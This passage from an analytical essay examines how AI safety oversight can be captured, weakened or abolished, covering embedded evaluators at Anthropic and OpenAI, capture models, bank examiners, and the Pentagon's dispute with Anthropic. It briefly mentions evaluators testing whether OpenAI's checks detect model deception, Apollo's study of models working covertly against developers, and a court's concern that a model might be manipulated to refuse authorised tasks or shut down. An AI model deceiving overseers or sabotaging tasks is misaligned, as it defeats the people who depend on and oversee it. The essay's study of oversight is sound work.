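Public comments leave a better record. American agencies usually have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them. Legal scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that officials come to rely on it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea on 2,664 comments sent to ten federal agencies about AI. Businesses were the largest group but cited relatively little evidence. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often.

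This usefully corrects the picture of companies overwhelming regulators with studies. But the fear of information capture is partly about volume, which a comparison of equal-length comments leaves out. Trade associations also represent companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies writing informally and their associations making the legal case.

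An agency can also cite a comment without being influenced by it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments only to reject them, particularly those from well-resourced groups. They may do this to protect a rule in court. Companies can make their case in private meetings too, which analyses of written comments miss.

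### Why an outcome that industry likes is not proof

A company may welcome a rule because it is a good rule, so its support alone does not show capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines capture as regulation being repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Carpenter's chapter on detecting capture calls for a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry sought the shift and plausibly caused a good part of it.

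OpenAI's programme for outside assessors is a useful test case. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory and one of the four, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

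The public has an interest in outsiders seeing enough to catch dangers that OpenAI has missed, and Altman's promise is a reasonable measure of "enough". The terms fell short of that promise in ways that suited OpenAI. They still gave outsiders more access than they had before September, since OpenAI was now letting assessors work inside the company. OpenAI caused the shortfall, because the terms needed its agreement. Its intent is harder to establish, since protecting trade secrets and avoiding scrutiny could both lead to the same restrictions.

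There is also no evidence that the assessors have changed their judgement to suit OpenAI. So far, this looks like a promise the company hasn't kept, which is fair to criticise but isn't yet capture. The case for capture would be much stronger if an assessor dropped an adverse finding after OpenAI objected and the drafts showed no better reason for dropping it.

### When silence pays

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) works out how much it takes to keep an inspector honest. In the model, an agency inspects a firm for the government and may find evidence that the firm wants hidden. The agency can conceal this evidence but cannot invent any, and the firm can offer it something in return for silence.

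That something is rarely an envelope of cash. It might be a future job or a research grant, and these are clumsy ways to pay someone. A firm may spend a fortune on a favour that is worth little to the person who receives it. Suppose that:

- G is the firm's gain from concealment.
- k is the share of any side payment that reaches the inspector.
- r is the inspector's reward for reporting.

The firm will spend at most G, so the inspector can get at most k × G for staying silent. No offer that the firm is willing to make will beat honesty if:

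r ≥ k × G

If hiding a bad test result lets a company release a model on time and earn an extra $500 million, and 2 percent of a side payment reaches the inspector, then the inspector's reward for reporting the result must be at least 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million. These figures are illustrative, but they show why even a small share reaching the inspector can be a serious problem when the stakes are large.

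Few governments would pay an inspector $10 million for one finding, although American securities law gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of large penalties. Reducing the other side of the inequality is often easier. Barring inspectors from working for the company for several years makes a job offer less valuable, which lowers k. Penalties lower G. If a hidden result has a 60 percent chance of coming out later and costing the company $500 million, the expected gain falls to $200 million and the necessary reward to $4 million.

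The model also assumes that the inspector can lose only the reward. An outside evaluator may also lose future access by publishing an unfavourable report. If that access is worth L to the evaluator, the condition becomes r ≥ k × G + L. With L at $3 million, the minimum reward in the original example rises to $13 million.

Other omissions are harder to fix by adding another variable to the condition. An inspector who shares the company's outlook may sincerely see nothing to report, however large the reward. An inspector who sees only what the company provides may never find the evidence. Large rewards could also encourage false alarms. Laffont and Tirole rule these out by assuming that nobody can invent evidence, but evidence about AI is often ambiguous enough to exaggerate without inventing anything. Many people also report wrongdoing for no reward. The condition is therefore a good check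 on money and jobs but is of little use for the other three channels.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a company while remaining employed by another organisation. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company gave the six METR employees equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

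Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of its terms. Its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. The two arrangements divide the powers like this:

| Power | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granting access | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member and decides on requests for more |
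| Paying | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redacting | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Delaying | Anthropic has no veto, but its redactions come before publication | OpenAI sees the report before release, but Transluce's published terms mention no right to delay it |
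| Ending | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilot ends after six weeks, and a fuller assessment needs further agreement |

The company appears in every row, so either arrangement would survive a serious dispute only if the company allowed it. Evaluators who refuse fees avoid the most obvious financial pressure but still depend on the company for information.

METR's early work at Anthropic gives some idea of how this works in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence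 METR had found most informative, because the company said it could help rival developers.

This is a drawback because readers cannot check the reasoning, and an honest evaluator and a captured one could publish much the same text. METR did negotiate the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

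METR also appears to have used its own judgement. It disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also pointed out a difference between two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders would probably never have learned this without an evaluator who could read both versions.

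Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, is not persuaded that METR is independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and accepts free model use worth a lot of money. Some of METR's funding also came through a programme supported by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

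The funding argument is the weakest of these. Gyges suspects that the grantmaker always intended the money for METR but admits having no proof. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to need free model use to survive, though the total doesn't show how independent the donors are. The social ties are more worrying, because friends can influence each other without noticing, and rules about payment won't prevent that. The most serious objection, which would hold even without any social ties, is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

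A team of six from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had skipped a test, Apollo would have to find a record of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited the conclusions.

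METR has a second role at OpenAI, where it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreement limits the first phase to that run, though METR can set its own priorities within it. The limit is a mild form of agenda-setting, but the largest run is a reasonable place to start because it is an obvious one to worry about.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, doesn't fit the word "overseer" well. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Refusing that much money counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that its subject might buy is directly exposed to the money channel. Goodfire's findings may well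 make the models safer, but a constraint map should list it as a source of technical help, not as an independent check.

OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should reduce k in Laffont and Tirole's condition. Transluce can also appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted report. This option matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, since the public will learn nothing about them from the assessment. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. The group still doubts that the nonprofit's oversight is independent enough, and notes that few details are available about either delay.

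### What bank examiners can teach

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he cited the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly apt. Bank examiners act for the government and have a legal right to the bank's records, and the bank cannot dismiss them. But their findings about individual banks are mostly confidential, whereas METR and Transluce publish theirs.

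Legal authority has not made bank examiners immune to capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and a culture that discouraged dissent. These examiners already had the powers that AI evaluators lack, so giving METR a statutory right of access would fix its lack of guaranteed access but still leave it open to capture.

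Moving examiners between banks is a common remedy, but agencies don't always use it. Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, again criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in June for not requiring rotation of the case managers on its supervisory teams. The drawback of rotation is that a new examiner takes time to understand a complicated bank. This drawback could be greater at an AI company, where few outsiders have the necessary skills and internal systems change within months.

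Examiners can also lose influence without anyone winning them over. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports risk managers' warnings that American authorities are replacing supervisors with banks' own auditors, which could compromise independence. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in the autumn the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Such policies may make examiners less effective even if they remain independent.

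The evidence on jobs is more reassuring. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi followed the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly hired regulators to reward leniency, we would expect fewer to leave at those times. Strict enforcement may instead make expertise in the rules more valuable to banks. This doesn't rule out favours in individual cases, but it is a reason not to assume that every former regulator was captured.

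Another study suggests a direct test for leniency. Federal and state regulators take turns examining some American banks on a fixed schedule, so neither chooses which banks it examines. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) used this arrangement and found that federal regulators downgraded banks almost twice as often as state regulators did. Differences between the banks are unlikely to explain this, because both sets of regulators examined the same ones. Capture might explain it, but state regulators could also have fewer resources or more concern for the local economy.

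AI companies could try something similar by having two organisations take turns assessing successive models, in an order fixed in advance. If one were consistently more lenient, that would be a reason to look at it more closely. But collecting enough cases would take years, and successive models differ much more than the same bank does from one year to the next. It would be quicker to give both organisations the same model and evidence, and have each write its conclusions before seeing the other's. They may still agree and both be wrong if they share the same friends and assumptions.

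### Whether capture is an argument against regulation

Some writers conclude that if regulators are so easy to capture, governments should be slow to create them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour the largest companies, which have strong reasons to shape them, while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. He would rely mostly on general law, such as fraud and negligence law, which courts already apply to new inventions.

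*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI companies would not be the only ones competing to influence a central regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, health-care providers and media companies, and any of them might press for rules that protect their business. A threat model could easily miss this. The usual definition of capture excludes influence by groups that the regulator does not oversee, but such influence can move a rule just as far from the public interest. The paper proposes a system of private governance instead, which is also exposed to capture.

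But self-regulation has the same weakness to a greater degree, because a company that judges its own models is its own overseer and already controls the money, the information and the agenda. Gyges argues that societies mostly reserve self-regulation for entertainment, such as film and video game ratings. However, professions like law also regulate themselves, as do American securities dealers under a government agency's supervision. Still, none of these examples involves companies judging alone whether their product could cause a catastrophe.

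Courts are better than self-regulation because both sides present evidence and the judge has no continuing relationship with the company. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed. That may be acceptable when a chatbot defames someone, but much less so for a biological weapon, where the damage could far exceed what the company can pay.

Carpenter and Moss's distinction between strong and weak capture offers a way to narrow the disagreement. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a different agency, and weak if industry influence makes regulation worse but the public still gains from having it. Only strong capture supports abolishing an agency, and the evidence on AI so far is far from establishing it. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared rules that were too weak, and a weak rule is often better than none.

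The exception is a weak rule that persuades people the problem has been dealt with. Gyges fears that embedded evaluators will have this effect and make real regulation less likely. Publishing the limits of an assessment along with its findings is a partial defence. Transluce plans to report which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and a legislature could require the same of any official AI inspector.

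## Testing whether the framework can be suspended, overridden or abolished

Someone with enough authority, or enough leverage over whoever has it, can suspend, override or abolish a rule without evading it or influencing the evaluator. This often happens lawfully and in public. Even an evaluator that hasn't been captured can lose its budget, its access or the law behind it. To look for these routes, an analyst goes through the constraint map and asks who could do this to each rule, how much warning its defenders would get, and what it would take to reverse the decision.

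| Route | Who has the power | Notice | How to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeal | A legislature, or a president for an executive order | Months for a law, possibly none for an order | Pass or sign it again |
| Postponement | Usually the legislature that set the date | Months | A new law, though the lost time is gone |
| Loss of funds | A legislature, a donor, or officials who refuse to spend | A budget cycle, or none | Restore the money and rehire the staff |
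| Changed remit | A minister, unless a statute fixes the body's purpose | Often none | Another minister's decision |
| Override by a higher authority | A national legislature or court | Months of debate or argument | Repeal of the overriding law, or an appeal |
| Coercion of whoever holds the constraint | A large customer, lender or government | A private threat with a deadline | A court order or a settlement |
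| Corporate restructuring | The board and investors, sometimes with an official's consent | Months if anyone must consent | Very hard once investors hold new rights |
| Litigation | Anyone with the right to sue, and then a judge | Months, or days for an emergency order | An appeal, or a redrafted rule |

A framework can be restored in law much faster than it recovers in practice. A president can reissue an order in an afternoon, but an agency that has lost its specialists may need years to replace them.

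### Revocation and changed remits

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and it lasted less than 15 months. According to The Conference Board's summary, the order set out principles, directed agencies to study AI's risks and provided for developers to share safety information with the government. That reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence.

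President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (The White House, 2025) lists it among 78 revocations and gives no reason specific to AI. He needed no vote or hearing. His team had signalled the repeal during the transition, so defenders had some warning, though no legal right to it.

Some of what agencies had done under the old order outlasted its revocation. Three days after revoking it, in The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. Agencies' own measures therefore stayed in place until officials acted on each one. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda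 on the government's own use of AI. Its replacements, issued that April, kept chief AI officers in the agencies and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

Congress's National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 also remained in force after the Biden order was revoked, and the notes under the Act in the U.S. Code list the revocation. They also show that a separate Biden order on AI infrastructure lasted until July 2025. An analyst should therefore trace each duty to the highest-ranking document that supports it and ask what would be left if a new president revoked everything below that level.

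In 2025, the British and American governments kept their AI safety institutes but renamed them and narrowed their purposes. They could do this by announcement because no statute fixed either institute's purpose. On 14 February, the British government announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for national security risks, and also gave it the task of resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

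Whether these changes weakened a constraint depends on which constraint the analyst has written down. They barely affected a rule that relied on government testers to find biological weapons risks, but a rule that relied on the British institute to look for discrimination lost its tester. The narrower remit may even have helped the institutes survive, by making them useful to governments with little interest in the rest of their work.

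### Postponement in the EU

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment postponing them came into force six days before that, on 27 July. According to The National Law Review's summary, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

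The European Parliament and the member states' governments made the delay law through an ordinary amendment. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2025, so everyone had about eight months' notice. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. This is fair, since companies can't easily prove that they meet an unfinished standard. But the delay also rewarded companies that had put off preparing.

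The amendment left much of the Act in place, including its bans on certain practices and its duties for general-purpose models, and added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images of people. But the postponement may have permanent effects, because the original Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the cutoff for that exemption moves with the starting date, every month of delay adds systems that may never have to comply.

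### Restructuring at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later controlled a company whose investors could earn only a limited return. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control of the company. It abandoned that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and based. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025.

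OpenAI removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 percent and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. In a statement that day, Delaware's attorney general listed the conditions for not objecting. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

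The notice lasted ten months because OpenAI needed two officials not to object, and outsiders used that time to press for changes. OpenAI credited its decision to keep the nonprofit in control to its talks with the attorneys general and the views of civic leaders. Reversing the restructuring would be much harder than stopping it would have been, since investors now own ordinary shares and would resist new limits on their returns. The surviving powers also depend on the people who hold them. The attorneys general can enforce the conditions, but they can't make the committee halt a release it considers safe.

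### Coercion and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms for military work prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the models. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two.

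On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. The Act had supported a safety reporting duty in 2023 and could now be used to remove a safety limit, so a constraint map should list what else an official could do with each legal power.

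Anthropic refused. On the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. The laws it chose were quicker. One omits the usual procedures for excluding a contractor and instead requires consultation, notice to Congress and a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon produced its four-page justification one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and the district court found nothing in the record about which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the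 determination under the other statute on 19 March, ten days after suing.

Because the Pentagon used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenge to the designation under the other law went before Rita Lin, a district judge in California.

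The courts disagreed. On 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. On 25 September, the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal, partly because an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

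Part of the disagreement was about what Anthropic could physically do. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model it had already delivered, and noted that the government had resorted to arguing that a future version might be sabotaged. The appeals court accepted a similar concern. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the court's view that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised.

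Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker one for Hegseth's attempt to end contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

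After both rulings, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, while the order to all federal agencies and the wider ban on contractors remained blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

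Anthropic kept the two limits in its terms, but they constrain the Pentagon only while it uses Claude. Hegseth had told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns. If one of them supplies a comparable model for all lawful uses, Anthropic's refusal may not change what the military does. A limit in one supplier's contract is therefore weak against a customer who can switch, even if the supplier holds firm. A statute binding the Pentagon itself would apply whichever supplier it used.

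The cost of refusing is harder to judge. Anthropic gave evidence in California that reinstating all the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces an April order in which the appeals court doubted the scale of the harm. The court cited a statement by Amodei that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and some evidence that the refusal had been good publicity. These estimates are not fully comparable, because the designation alone affects much less business than the full set of measures. A smaller company with one dominant customer might have given in before any court could help.

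*Comprehension Decay Went Live This Week*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written as the deadline arrived, argues that voluntary frameworks have no mechanism to resist coercion by a government. The post is right about the mechanism, although coercion doesn't always succeed. Anthropic did resist, but it relied on constitutional rights, courts and its commercial strength, none of which its own policies could have supplied.

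### Federal preemption of state law

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Taft's *Executive Order 14148* describes that order as aimed at burdensome and fragmented state regulation, in favour of a single national framework. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so laws such as California's SB 53 remain in force until Congress or a court displaces them. The prospect of a lawsuit may still discourage other states from passing similar laws.

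A single federal law could be stronger than the state laws it replaced, but it would also be easier to abolish. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six AI governance arrangements partly on resilience, which includes having no single point of failure. Algorithms that help American judges with sentencing get an "adequate" rating because states decide separately whether to use them, so one bad decision can't compromise the whole country. The drawback is that no national body monitors the tools. Rost stresses that these are one analyst's ratings, but the same trade-off applies to federal preemption of state laws. Congress could keep some redundancy by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further.

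### Running a pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, a group imagines that a plan has already failed and then explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A version for finding routes of abolition could go like this:

1. The facilitator announces that two years have passed, the rule no longer stops anyone, and nobody ever broke it.
2. Each participant spends ten minutes alone writing down how this happened.
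3. The participants take turns reading out one cause each until they have no more.
4. For each cause, the group names the person who had the power, the clause that gave it and the warning that defenders received.
5. The group picks the most plausible causes, chooses an early sign of each and assigns someone to watch for it.

Asking participants to assume that nobody broke the rule turns their attention from cheating to repeal, budgets and pressure. Having them write alone matters because junior staff may hesitate to suggest aloud that their own board will abandon the policy.

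The evidence for the method is modest. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in *Back to the Future* (1989) that people produced more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. The study did not test whether those reasons were correct, although people often cite it as if it had. A pre-mortem is also limited to what its participants can imagine. In early 2025, a group at Anthropic might not have thought of a supply chain designation, which was unprecedented for a company like theirs. But the group could well have thought of a government customer demanding different terms, and a plan for that would have helped.

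### Running a tabletop exercise

A tabletop exercise tests how people would use their powers under pressure. Participants play roles in a fictional crisis, and a control team introduces new events, called injects, at set times. For a company with a usage limit like Anthropic's, the roles could include the chief executive, the head of safety, two directors, an outside evaluator, an investor, a rival and a defence ministry. The control team plays the courts and the press. The people playing the ministry should make a real effort to get the limit removed, since a half-hearted attempt will reveal few weaknesses.

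| Time | Inject | What observers record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | The ministry demands an end to the limit within 72 hours | Who may answer, and which document says so |
| 30 minutes | The rival accepts the ministry's terms | Any proposal for softer wording, and who would have to approve it |
| 60 minutes | The ministry excludes the company under an emergency law and withholds its evidence | How long the company takes to find the right court and deadline |
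| 90 minutes | The investor offers new funding if the board settles | Any power that someone uses but the constraint map omits |
| 120 minutes | Two courts give conflicting rulings | What each player now believes the company may do |

Observers who play no role should record each decision, its time, the information behind it and the clause that allowed it. They should also note when anyone outside the company first learned of a change. Afterwards, the group compares this log with the constraint map. If the chief executive suspended the limit by telephone but the map lists only the board as able to do so, either the map is wrong or the company cannot enforce its own procedure.

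The best-documented exercise on AI governance is probably Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several rounds. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but repeatedly struggled to keep them robust. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game, and races between teams were destabilising.

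These games can show that a sequence of events is possible and that intelligent people may fail to see it coming. They can also reveal practical gaps, such as an agreement that nobody has the means to verify. But they can't show how likely any outcome is. The designers chose the roles, the rules and the pace of technology, so frequent races may partly reflect those choices. Players also risk nothing real, so someone playing a chief executive can give up billions of dollars for a principle more easily than an actual chief executive can. And the paper relies on what facilitators noticed, not on a controlled comparison between different rules. To test whether a supermajority requirement helps, researchers could run the same scenario many times, with and without it, and compare how often the agreement survived.

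### Credible commitment

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, and the main argument for it comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a plan that is best today may stop being best once other people have acted on it. Suppose an AI company promises to delay dangerous models, and cautious researchers join because of the promise. After they join, the company may benefit more from releasing a dangerous model than from keeping the promise. Researchers who foresee this won't believe the promise. The company can therefore gain by making the promise hard to break, because others won't rely on it otherwise.

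Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied this idea to seventeenth-century England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Kings had often failed to repay loans on time. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent for more of its actions, and lenders had more reason to expect repayment. Government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million within a decade. Economic historians still dispute how much of this growth was due to the new constitution, since England was also fighting a major war then and its borrowing costs stayed high for some time.

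The objection is that a rule that is hard to change is also hard to correct. A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose that:

- a is the chance that someone tries to remove the rule when it is needed.
- L is the loss if they succeed.
- w is the chance that the rule turns out to be badly designed.
- D is the loss if nobody corrects it.

Suppose also that entrenchment cuts the success rate of harmful removals from 50 to 10 percent, and the success rate of needed corrections from 90 to 40 percent. It is then worthwhile if:

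a × L × 0.4 > w × D × 0.5

With a at 20 percent, L at 100, w at 60 percent and D at 20, the left side is 8 and the right side is 6, so entrenchment helps. If w, the chance that the rule is badly designed, is 90 percent, the right side rises to 9 and entrenchment does harm. These numbers are invented, but the example supports entrenching the parts of a framework that are least likely to be mistaken, such as the duty to publish test results or the independence of whoever judges them. Technical thresholds and testing methods should stay easy to amend because they quickly become outdated. If postponing the EU's high-risk duties had required near-unanimity, for example, they might have started before the standards were ready.

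### Supermajorities, funding and outside enforcers

A supermajority requirement makes tightening a rule as difficult as loosening it, unless drafters treat the two differently. California's voters did so in their 2020 privacy law, which the legislature can amend by simple majority, but only in ways that further the law's purpose. A court may end up deciding whether an amendment meets that condition. The provision also doesn't stop the agency that applies the law from being lenient. In 2025, the agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after objections from businesses and the governor.

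Independent funding protects an overseer from legislators who would rather cut its budget than repeal its mandate. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual budgets, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, a new acting director told staff to stop most work and declined to request the next instalment of funding. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. An AI inspectorate with the same design would be safe from a hostile budget committee but not from a hostile director, so the threat model should include who can appoint and dismiss its head as well as where its money comes from.

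Outside enforcers did better in the cases above. Two attorneys general helped preserve the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, and a federal judge blocked much of the government's campaign against Anthropic. Each had legal authority that the party trying to remove the constraint could not withdraw. But enforcers have interests too, and their successors may have different ones. Most American states elect their attorneys general, and an AI company can spend money on those elections.

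A compulsory delay before an amendment takes effect is a form of entrenchment with fewer drawbacks. It still allows every correction, and it gives opponents time to object, sue or resign in public before the change applies. A 90-day delay would be awkward if a test turned out to be dangerous or useless, so drafters could let urgent changes take effect at once if an outside evaluator agreed that they did not weaken the rule.

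## Measuring erosion across revisions

A mandatory delay before an amendment helps a rule's defenders only if they can tell what the amendment changes. This can be hard for AI companies' safety frameworks, because most published assessments score the current text with little comparison to the version it replaced.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies about twice a year. Anthropic received a C+ overall in winter 2025, then dropped its commitment to pause, and received a C+ again in July 2026. The institute noticed the change, and its written findings criticise four companies for weakening or abandoning such pledges. But the overall grade averages six areas of safety practice, so gains in some areas can offset a loss in another. Each grade also describes a company on only one date, so measuring erosion requires comparing assessments from different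 dates.

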